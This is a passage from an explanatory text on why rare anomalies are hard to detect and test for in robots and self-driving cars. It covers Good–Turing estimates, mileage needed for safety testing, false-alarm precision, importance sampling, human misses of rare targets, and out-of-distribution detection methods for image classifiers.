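A log of past anomalies contains some information about those still to come. Suppose that over 10,000 picks an engineer writes down 40 anomalies: glare 20 times, a crushed carton 9 times, a slipped grip 6 times, two items in the gripper twice, and a shoe, a torn bag and a wasp once each. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime work on codes, puts the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen kind at

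N₁ / n,

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. Here that is 3/10,000. Since anomalies turned up in 40 of 10,000 picks, about 3 in 40 of the next anomalies, or 7.5%, should be of a new kind.

Only three of the 10,000 picks in the log, the shoe, the torn bag and the wasp, are of a kind that appears just once. If the picks had come in a random order, any of them would have been equally likely to come last, so the probability that the last pick was of a new kind would have been 3 in 10,000. The probability for the next pick is almost the same.

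With only three such cases, the estimate is rough, and the true figure could easily be twice as high. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts anomalies into kinds, and it assumes that the warehouse doesn't change. If the estimate is right, a monitor that recognised all seven known kinds perfectly, and nothing else, would still miss about 7.5% of future anomalies.

Collecting more data may not lower that share quickly. If the log grows to 100,000 picks and 30 kinds have been seen only once, the estimate is still 3 in 10,000. Engineers call this pattern, in which new kinds keep appearing, a *long tail*. If only five kinds had been seen once, the extra data would have lowered the estimate to 1 in 20,000.

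### Why rare examples get lost in training

Even when a data set contains rare cases, a network may learn little from them. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this difficulty, combined with the great variety of traffic scenes, is the root cause of self-driving cars' safety problems.

To train a network, a program computes the change to the network's weights that would improve its result on each example, then applies the average of these changes over many examples. Liu and Feng consider a task in which the changes from ordinary examples point in random directions. These changes cancel out in the long run, but they leave noise in any finite sample.

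Suppose each pick by the gripper that jams in 1 of 10,000 picks suggests a change to a single weight, typically of size 1, up or down. These changes average zero over ordinary picks and 0.5 in the useful direction over jams, so the average over all picks is only 0.00005 in the useful direction. The random error in an average of n changes is about 1/√n, so it takes 400 million picks to reduce the error to the size of that average. If the program sets the change from every ordinary pick to zero, the error shrinks to 0.01/√n, and 40,000 picks are enough, even though only about four of them contain a jam.

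Liu and Feng prove more generally that if rare events make up a fraction ρ of the data, zeroing out the ordinary examples reduces the variance of the estimated change by a factor of at least 1/ρ. The proof assumes that changes are typically as large for ordinary examples as for rare ones, which Liu and Feng defend mainly for the start of training, when the weights are still random. Once a network handles ordinary picks well, those picks probably produce smaller changes and so add less noise. The factor of 10,000 therefore seems closer to a worst case than to what we should expect.

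One obvious remedy, training on the rare events alone, requires someone to decide first which events those are. Liu and Feng point out that a car has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing, as well as from crashes. A recording of a crash may also contain minutes of uneventful driving that ought to be left out. They also note that research on unbalanced image collections mostly deals with about 100 common examples for each rare one, whereas in driving the ratio may reach a million to one.

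A one-class detector avoids this difficulty by training on normal data only. Its designers still need anomalies to find out how many it misses.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

The best-known calculation of how rarity lengthens testing is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), which estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

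That is the lower bound, for a fleet with a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock's other questions can be answered only by counting actual deaths.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
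| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which is why the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. The closer their death rate is to that of human drivers, the more miles the comparison takes. If the cars were 5% safer instead of 20%, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles.

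A fleet of 5,000 cars instead of 100 would drive the 11 billion miles in about ten years instead of 518. The cars would have changed by then, and the journal version of *Driving to safety* notes that even more miles may be necessary if developers improve the vehicles during the test. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers have to supplement test driving with simulation and other methods, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

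The calculation counts every death, whether the cause was a strange object or a badly executed lane change, so it applies to learned routines as much as to anomalies. A routine that fails once in 92 million miles is as hard to test as any anomaly detector. Anomalies are rare almost by definition, but many useful routines can be judged by common outcomes. If an arm drops one bottle in a hundred, for example, an engineer can measure that rate in an afternoon.

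### Why most alarms can be false

Rarity also affects a monitor once it is in service. Suppose anomalies occur in 1 of 1,000 picks, and a monitor detects 95% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of normal picks. Over 100,000 picks, it would detect about 95 of 100 anomalies and raise about 4,995 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
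| Anomalies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal picks | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, about 1 in 54. In general, if anomalies have a rate p, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Statisticians call this share the *precision*. When p is very small, precision depends mostly on how f compares with p. The monitor in the example would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, some fifty times lower than its current rate, for half its alarms to be real. Raising its detection rate to 100% would add only five true alarms.

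Since AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, a monitor can score well in a test where half the cases are anomalies and still raise too many false alarms in a warehouse, where anomalies are rare. At ten seconds a pick, this monitor would raise an alarm about every three minutes. A monitor that judged every camera image separately would have many more chances to raise a false alarm, so some designers choose thresholds that bound false alarms over a whole rollout.

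How much false alarms matter depends on what the robot does after each one. If it takes a second photograph and carries on, 4,995 false alarms take up an hour or two over 278 hours of work. If it calls a person who needs a minute to look, they take up 83 hours of people's time. If a car brakes hard at every alarm, false alarms are themselves dangerous.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, looked for a way to train failure predictors when there are more than 10,000 normal cases for each critical one. They report that existing methods either raise too many false alarms or miss critical events. Repeating the rare examples during training can make a network memorise them, while discarding normal examples loses information.

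Their method works in stages. A first network discards the clearly safe cases, with a threshold low enough to keep nearly all critical ones. If it removed 99% of normal cases, for instance, a ratio of 10,000 normal cases to each critical one would become 100 to 1. A second network then learns to sort the harder cases that remain, and a final stage adjusts it using only the runs that ended in a critical event. Bai and colleagues found that this beat the usual methods on a simulated moon lander and a simulated two-legged walker, both standard test problems. Failures in simulation do no damage, so researchers can generate as many as they like, which they can't do with a real warehouse arm.

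### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator that can produce failures easily can also produce them more often than they occur in reality, which makes the real failure rate difficult to work out. *Importance sampling* estimates that rate by giving each simulated run a weight.

Suppose 1 bottle in 1,000 is greasy, and the arm drops a tenth of the greasy bottles and none of the others. The true drop rate is 1 in 10,000, but the engineer doesn't know that. The method then has four steps:

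1. Change the simulator so that half of all bottles are greasy.
2. Run 1,000 picks. About 500 bottles are greasy, and the arm drops about 50 of them.
3. Give each greasy pick a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated one, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
4. Add up the weights of the dropped bottles and divide by the number of picks. The result is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is 1 in 10,000.

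Without the change, it would take about 500,000 simulated picks to see 50 drops.

In this example the engineer already suspected grease. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) instead let a program search for the dangerous conditions. They simulated six vehicles, including the car under test, on a 2 km stretch of a Californian motorway. To make the other five drive like people, they trained networks on recordings of real traffic. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run.

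The program starts from realistic traffic and runs a batch of simulations. It picks out the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 1%, and shifts the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards the values in those runs. It then repeats the process with the new settings. Under the final settings, the other cars boxed in the test car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. A last set of runs with these settings, weighted as above, gives the probability of a dangerous event in ordinary traffic.

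O'Kelly and colleagues report that this method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of plain simulations. For one rare event, 1.3 million plain simulations gave a probability of 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 simulations, the weighted method gave 19.8 ± 8.9 and the plain method 20.0 ± 14.1. Plain simulation would need about two and a half times as many runs to match the smaller error. However, this comparison leaves out the search, which took another 500,000 simulations in 100 batches. For a single estimate, plain simulation would have needed fewer simulations overall. The search is worthwhile if engineers want many estimates or mainly want a collection of dangerous scenes to study.

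The gain can also shrink as a simulator becomes more detailed, because the weights for separate variables multiply. If shifting each variable raises the average squared weight by 10%, shifting 100 independent variables raises it by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A few runs with enormous weights then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say this is why most such tests have covered only short scenes with few other road users, and O'Kelly and colleagues had to restrict their search to keep the calculation stable.

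A simulator contains only what someone put into it. The program could vary where the other cars started, how fast they went and how they drove, but it could never have found a mattress on the road, since the model contained no mattresses. An event with zero probability in the simulator never occurs there, so there is nothing to reweight. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the calculated probability means something only if the traffic model is accurate. They add that the search can still find dangerous scenes when the model is somewhat wrong, but this applies only to scenes the model can produce. Simulation thus removes most of the wait for anomalies that someone foresaw, but it doesn't produce the kinds that the Good–Turing estimate counts as unseen.

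### Handing rare cases to people

People also do worse when the thing they are looking for is rare. This is a drawback of leaving rare cases to human watchers, even though a person can recognise a mattress or a wasp without special training. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1 picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

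Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment but gave half the participants a key for correcting their previous answer. Twenty young adults looked for a tool in displays of up to 18 photographs of objects. Without the key, people missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when 2% did. With the key, people missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often saw the rare tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They expected little effect of this kind in radiology, where a doctor may study an image for 30 to 90 seconds.

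Later evidence from radiology went against that expectation. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. According to a news summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, because only the clinical readings were part of ordinary work. Another experiment on medical images, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses, possibly because its task was easy.

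*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review so far, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and supports the effect. It separated how well people can tell targets from other things, which corresponds to a detector's AUROC, from how much evidence they want before they answer "present", which corresponds to its threshold. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold substantially, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals' thresholds shifted about as much as novices' did.

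Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people were told after every picture whether they were right. Most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, which presumably teaches people to expect nothing. Someone watching a robot seldom gets such prompt feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

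However, in most of the experiments targets appeared in 2% to 5% of pictures, and robots' anomalies can be far rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials from a luggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so they probably missed more of them both because the items were unfamiliar and because they didn't expect to see them. An anomaly that someone watching a robot has never seen before would also be both unfamiliar and unexpected.

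Attempts to remove the effect have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe's group tried having two people search together, making people answer more slowly, and several other changes. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases into breast screening did no better than having two people read each image. In an experiment with 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) traced the misses mainly to drifting attention. If that is right, regular breaks may help more than a correction key.

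A monitor can make the watcher's job easier by passing on only the cases that raise an alarm, much as driverless taxi companies have remote helpers for vehicles that get stuck. In the example, the monitor raises the share of anomalies among the cases the reviewer sees from 0.1% to 1.9%, almost exactly the share in the rarest condition that Fleck and Mitroff tested. If the reviewer performed like their volunteers, they would miss 31% of the 95 detected anomalies without a correction key and so catch 66 of the original 100. With a key, they would catch about 86. These figures are only rough guides, because judging a robot's camera image differs from finding a blurred hammer. But they suggest that lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help, because the reviewer would have about 195 alarms to check instead of 5,090, and roughly half of them would be real, as in the condition where Wolfe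 and colleagues' volunteers missed only 7%.

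## Experiments on image classifiers shown unfamiliar objects

The simplest way to test anomaly detectors outside the worst case is to train an image classifier on some kinds of object and then show it others. Photo collections contain plenty of unfamiliar objects, so researchers don't have to wait for a rare event. Most detectors in these tests compute an anomaly score from numbers the classifier already produces when it classifies an image. The tests therefore also measure how much learning a task helps a network detect things outside that task.

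### Two families of detector

A classifier first turns an image x into a list of features h(x), often 512 or 2,048 numbers. For each class k that it knows, it multiplies these features by a list of learned weights w_k and adds up the results. The sum is the *logit* of that class:

z_k = w_k · h(x).

The *softmax* function then turns the K logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

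One family of detectors uses these outputs. The best-known one takes the largest of the probabilities, the *maximum softmax probability*, and flags the image when it is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this method in 2016 as a simple baseline, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still ranks it among the most competitive.

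Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network is trained to classify only cars and trucks, and a photograph of a truck gets a logit of 9 for "truck" and 5 for "car". The probability of "truck" is then 98.2%. If a photograph of a dog gets logits of 4 and 0, the probability of "truck" is again 98.2%. A detector that uses the *maximum logit* could tell the two photographs apart, because the maximum is 9 for the truck and 4 for the dog.

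The other family measures distance between features. The *Mahalanobis score* is

M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature list of class c in the training data, and the matrix Σ records how much the features normally vary around these averages, separately and together. The formula measures how far the image lies from the nearest class, in units of normal variation. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another, independently, by 3, a departure of 3 adds 9 to the score in the first feature but only 1 in the second.

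Researchers have known for a decade that a classifier's confidence alone is not a reliable sign of whether an object is familiar. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting images with a low softmax probability helped somewhat, but did not deal with "fooling images", which are unrecognisable to people but which a network assigns to a class with high confidence. The paper proposed OpenMax, a method that compares an image's pattern of activations with the patterns typical of each class.

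### What a classifier doesn't need to represent

A network might be able to tell a car from a truck using only features for the height of the body and the shape of the rear, with no feature for fur. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) explains this in terms of information. Naming one of k classes takes log₂ k bits, so one bit is enough for cars and trucks, and ten are enough for 1,000 classes. Training a classifier tends to remove information that isn't needed to choose among the known classes, but that information may be what distinguishes an unfamiliar object.

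Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of cars and trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks with high confidence. Its confidence scores for dogs and for real trucks had almost the same distribution, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

They also trained a larger network, a ResNet-18, on airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of new images from these classes, compared with about 33% for guessing. But its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, since nothing in its training required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

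Li and colleagues chose these classes to show the mechanism clearly, since a network trained on cats has difficulty identifying a dog as unfamiliar. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to mistake new categories for familiar ones, with high confidence, when they closely resemble the training categories. The warehouse arm would probably identify a shoe as unfamiliar more easily than a bottle of the wrong product.

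### Avoidable and unavoidable error

A detector can fail because its features lack the necessary information or because its score uses them poorly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a simple classifier that is given the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, labeled as such, and learns the best flat boundary between them. They then tested it on further images from the same sources. Real detectors don't get such labels, so the oracle's performance estimates the best that any score could do with those features. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, as irreducible.

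They applied this to four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The unfamiliar images came from Textures (surface patterns), iNaturalist (plants and animals) and ImageNet-OOD (objects from categories outside the 1,000). On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the particular anomaly. Suppose a shoe differs from normal products by three standard deviations in each of five features, and in nothing else. A Mahalanobis score that uses only those five features would separate shoes from products almost perfectly. If the score also includes 495 features that vary at random, the shoe's differences still add about 45 to its score, but normal products now score 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32.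 The AUROC falls to roughly 0.83.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by finding the main directions in which the features of familiar and unfamiliar images vary, and keeping only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average. For the two *vision transformers*, a newer type of network, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the best directions depended on the anomaly, so an engineer who doesn't know what the next anomaly will be can't know which features to keep. For one of these transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

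Garrepalli had earlier run a similar analysis on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and hid some of the classes during training. The table lists AUROCs for the best features he found, which came from networks trained both to classify images and to reconstruct them.

| | CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 unknown) | CIFAR-100 (80 known, 20 unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Best practical score | 0.787 | 0.724 |
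| Oracle using the same features | 0.983 | 0.828 |
| Oracle using features trained on all the classes | 0.997 | 0.857 |

Training for a task evidently discards less information than the argument about bits might suggest. The network that produced the CIFAR-10 features had never seen the four unknown classes, yet the features contained nearly everything needed to detect those classes. Most of the loss occurred in the scoring, and Garrepalli concluded that research should concentrate on better scoring methods, although he thought better features were also necessary when there are many known classes.

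Li and colleagues would answer that the oracle does well because it was shown the anomalies. If the useful features differ from one anomaly to the next, a better score can't close all of the gap, because that requires knowing what to look for. This seems to explain why the gap exists, but not how much of it a good general-purpose score might close. The maximum logit, for example, reached 0.717 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary classifier features, while two standard outlier detectors applied to the same features scored 0.510 and 0.441, no better than guessing.

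The word "irreducible" applies only to one network's features and depends on the oracle. Two of Garrepalli's oracles used the same CIFAR-10 features but scored 0.983 and 0.851. They differed only in whether they had learned to answer "known or unknown" or to name the known class as well. A weak oracle can therefore make features look less informative than they are, and Li and colleagues' oracle could only draw flat boundaries.

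The images themselves are not hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues stress that a dog is obviously distinguishable from a truck, and the last row of Garrepalli's table shows that a network can separate the classes once it has trained on all of them. Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*, state that people outperform every algorithm at recognising what doesn't belong to a task, but their experiment did not test this claim. They timed people looking for images of one class among images of another, and used about 121,000 of these timings to improve a network's training.

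### Confidence answers a different question

Softmax probabilities indicate which of a network's classes an image most likely belongs to, but a detector has to determine whether the image belongs to any of them. Li and colleagues looked for mismatches between the two and found both images outside every class that received a high probability for one, and images from a known class that received no high probability.

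A network can reasonably give a familiar image low confidence, because many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the 1,000 classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also give some unfamiliar images high confidence. On pictures of striped surfaces from Textures, the scores did about as well as guessing, perhaps because stripes are strong evidence for some ImageNet classes.

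They then tested 14 networks on all three unfamiliar collections. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the maximum softmax probability also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average, which is better than the 95% that random guessing would accept. Three related scores, including the maximum logit, accepted more than 60% on average. Adding a confidence score to a Mahalanobis score helped some networks on Textures but showed no clear advantage on the other collections.

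### Better models of normal images can detect worse

Generative models can fail to detect anomalies, even though they seem better suited to the task than classifiers because they don't sort images into classes. Zhang and colleagues explained how such a model can imitate normal data well and still rank anomalies as more normal than that data. Li and colleagues found that improving the model can even make detection worse.

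The paper gives an example with a single reading, in which a poor model of normal data detects anomalies better than a perfect one. Normal readings follow a bell curve around 0 and anomalies a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is also a bell curve, with an adjustable centre. Centred on 0, it fits normal data perfectly, and its density separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.855. Centred far to the left, for example at −100, it fits normal data extremely badly, but it rates higher readings as more abnormal, and its AUROC rises to 0.921.

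The absurd model scores higher because its error happens to be in a direction that helps it detect these anomalies. If the anomalies clustered around −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the accurate model would still score 0.855. The example therefore doesn't show that engineers should prefer bad models.

In some tests on real images, models that fitted familiar images worse were also better at detecting unfamiliar ones. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a generative model in which the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud around their average. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured shape of these clouds with a sphere. Each step made the model fit familiar images worse and detect ImageNet-OOD images better. They also trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested them on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles.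 The models with the worst fit detected these images poorly, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as the fit improved.

Finally, they tested a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to remove noise from pictures. Pictures that it restores badly should be unfamiliar. This test worked reasonably well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because the model often restored surfaces of a kind it had never trained on. That ability is useful for generating images, but it makes restoration quality a poor way to detect unfamiliar ones.

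### The familiarity hypothesis

Garrepalli's best practical score was the maximum logit, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* also found that scores sensitive to the size of the features tended to do best. Garrepalli cites an explanation now known as the *familiarity hypothesis*, which holds that the maximum logit works because it detects the absence of familiar features, and that it largely fails to detect the presence of new ones.

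A logit is a weighted sum of feature activations, and training gives large positive weights to the features that usually accompany a class. For a truck, these features might respond to wheels, a cab and a flat cargo bed. An unfamiliar object tends to activate fewer of them, so all the logits are lower, including the largest. In one network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features exceeded a fixed level of activity on familiar images, compared with about six on unfamiliar ones.

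One of the two mistakes the hypothesis predicts is a false alarm, which should occur when part of a familiar object is hidden, because this removes familiar features. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis tested this by heavily blurring the main object in photographs of known classes. Blurring reduced the AUROC with which the maximum logit separated known from unknown classes from 0.671 to 0.540, because the detector gave the blurred familiar objects scores close to those of the unfamiliar ones. A picking arm's gripper similarly hides part of a bottle every time the arm reaches for one.

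The detector will probably also miss a strange object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object supplies all the features needed for a high logit. A wasp on a bottle may leave the score for "bottle" almost unchanged. A robot that first locates each object and then scores it separately avoids some of these misses, but only if the object locator finds the wasp.

*COSTARR* (2025) accepts this account and adds that when a feature has a weight near zero for a class, multiplying by that weight removes nearly all trace of the feature from the logit. The network may have responded strongly to something odd, but this last step hides the response. *COSTARR* therefore compares the features before and after the multiplication. This can recover responses that the classifier has suppressed, but it can't supply features that the network never learned.

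### Repairs and their costs

If the trouble is that a classifier never sees anything unfamiliar, an obvious remedy is to show it some. In *outlier exposure*, training uses a second set of images that belong to none of the classes. The network learns to name the normal images as usual, and to spread its probability evenly over all classes for the outliers. It minimises

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)],

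where ℓ measures how far the network's prediction f is from the desired answer, y is the correct class of a normal image x, u gives equal probability to every class for an outlier x′, and α sets how much the outliers count.

Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their test collections but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% on pictures of the same ten classes that had been altered or came from other sources. Training a network to be less confident about a wide range of images also makes it less confident about unusual pictures of the classes it was trained to recognize.

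*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that outlier exposure, which trains a classifier with example outliers, scored almost perfectly on standard tests with small images but did worse on larger collections. The paper attributes this difference to the training outliers. In the small tests, they resembled the test outliers, as measured by distance between features. For ImageNet, it was hard to find a set that reflected the range of possible shifts.

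A more direct version adds a class called "unknown". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the unknown class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This approach is sensible for a robot when engineers can foresee the anomalies, such as the five or six things that most often fall onto a particular conveyor belt. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose representative examples for driving, where the unexpected object is different each time.

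An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same data. Engineers treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of unfamiliarity, so they don't need examples of anomalies. The uncertainty in the networks' average prediction combines the uncertainty in each network's own prediction, for instance because an image is blurred, with the disagreement between networks, which researchers call *epistemic* uncertainty.

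Li and colleagues object that disagreement among the networks measures uncertainty about the right model, which shrinks as data accumulate. With unlimited normal data, all the networks would agree and the detector would flag nothing as unfamiliar. They demonstrated the trend with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks built on fixed features, using a mathematical approximation to a large ensemble. As the training set grew, detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single classifier. The objection is weaker for robots that learn from few examples. The members of an ensemble trained on 185 demonstrations of cable insertion may well still disagree in ways that help detect anomalies.

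### The case for large pretrained models

The strongest objection to these results is that the networks were trained on too few kinds of objects. A network trained only on cars and trucks has no features for dogs, but few engineers would now build a robot's vision system that way. They start with a model trained on a very wide range of images and adapt it to the job. That model's training images probably included many shoes and wasps, so it can represent what makes them different even if the task doesn't involve them.

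Li and colleagues' test of 14 networks supports this. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that four of the networks accepted as normal, as judged by maximum softmax probability. CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2 was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% |
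| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% |
| CLIP (large) | 69% | 54% |
| DINOv2 (largest) | 56% | 48% |

With the other three confidence scores, the largest DINOv2 network accepted between 45% and 47% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images. This relation was roughly linear up to moderate accuracy. Among the most accurate networks, detection depended more on their pretraining data.

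The researchers who proposed the familiarity hypothesis ran a controlled experiment to isolate the benefit of broader training. They picked ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as unknown. A network trained only on the known classes detected the unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.757. When they also trained it on the remaining 80 classes, but still scored images only by the logits of the original ten, the AUROC rose to 0.886. Training on bottles, shoes and tools together should thus help a robot whose job involves only bottles notice unfamiliar objects.

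A few of the strongest results in the wider comparison came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Their detection scores rose sharply, although their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. These results are contaminated as a test of how networks handle the unknown, because the "unfamiliar" objects were in the training data. An engineer might reasonably reply that pretraining is meant to have this effect, since few objects will be new to a model that has already seen nearly everything that could appear on the table.

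Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and they recommend it to anyone who uses a classifier for detection, but they found that the improvement was slow. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC for ImageNet-OOD stayed below 0.95, which leaves an error of over 5% that they consider irreducible. The practical scores were clearly worse than the oracle's, mostly because of irrelevant features. As a model grows, it gains features unrelated to shoes along with those that help it represent a shoe.

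DINOv2 dates from 2023, and stronger models have appeared since, so pretraining may be able to achieve more than these figures show. The slow trend also comes from a collection of images chosen to be difficult. However, the internet images used for pretraining are more likely to include wasps than a particular cable sitting half a millimetre too high in its hole.

### When a system should generalise instead

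In all these tests, the correct response to an unfamiliar image is to reject it. Li and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim in many applications, because the system should be able to handle changed inputs. A program that reads scans should work on images from another hospital, and one that reads handwriting should, if possible, also read type. If a warehouse installs dimmer lamps, the picking arm should keep packing bottles, but a detector that correctly reported every image as out-of-distribution would stop the arm at each pick.

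One of their own results illustrates the difficulty. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar material. It was no less confident on sentence pairs based on image captions, and a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs accepted at least 95% of the new ones, which is no better than guessing at which pairs are unfamiliar. But the caption pairs involve the same task in a different style, so if the model still answers them correctly, its confidence is justified and an alarm would be a mistake.

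Engineers also design networks to ignore many changes. An object recogniser should give the same answer when a bottle moves to the left or the picture becomes grainy, so training often includes shifted and distorted copies of images. The better this works, the less the network's confidence reveals that anything has changed. Li and colleagues therefore consider it self-defeating to use that confidence to detect covariate shift, in which the images change but the right answer stays the same.

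A semantic shift should still trigger an alarm, because even a classifier that generalises well cannot correctly label a shoe as one of the thirty products. The arm should accept a bottle in dim light and reject a shoe in good light, even though the dim bottle may differ from the training images in far more pixels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* proposes a measure called Outlier-Aware Accuracy to account for the tension between tolerating a shift and detecting it.

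Generalisation also has limits. The classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested lost more than half its accuracy on brightened photographs, although the correct labels stayed the same. At some brightness, it becomes better for the robot to stop than to carry on. That point depends on how often the robot is wrong and how much harm a mistake does, and a measure of unfamiliarity doesn't include either.

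## Experiments on defective goods and road obstacles

Some anomalies are new objects, such as a shoe on the packing table, but many are small flaws in familiar things, such as a scratch on a bottle. Researchers have collected thousands of photographs of real flaws and marked the pixels that show the damage, so they can test whether a detector detects a flaw and where it locates it. Many detectors are now almost perfect on the best-known collection, but one of them does little better than guessing on products photographed in Amazon's warehouses.

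### How PatchCore compares an image with normal ones

That detector is PatchCore. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a method for factories that have photographs of undamaged products only. PatchCore uses a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, so it needs no training on the factory's products.

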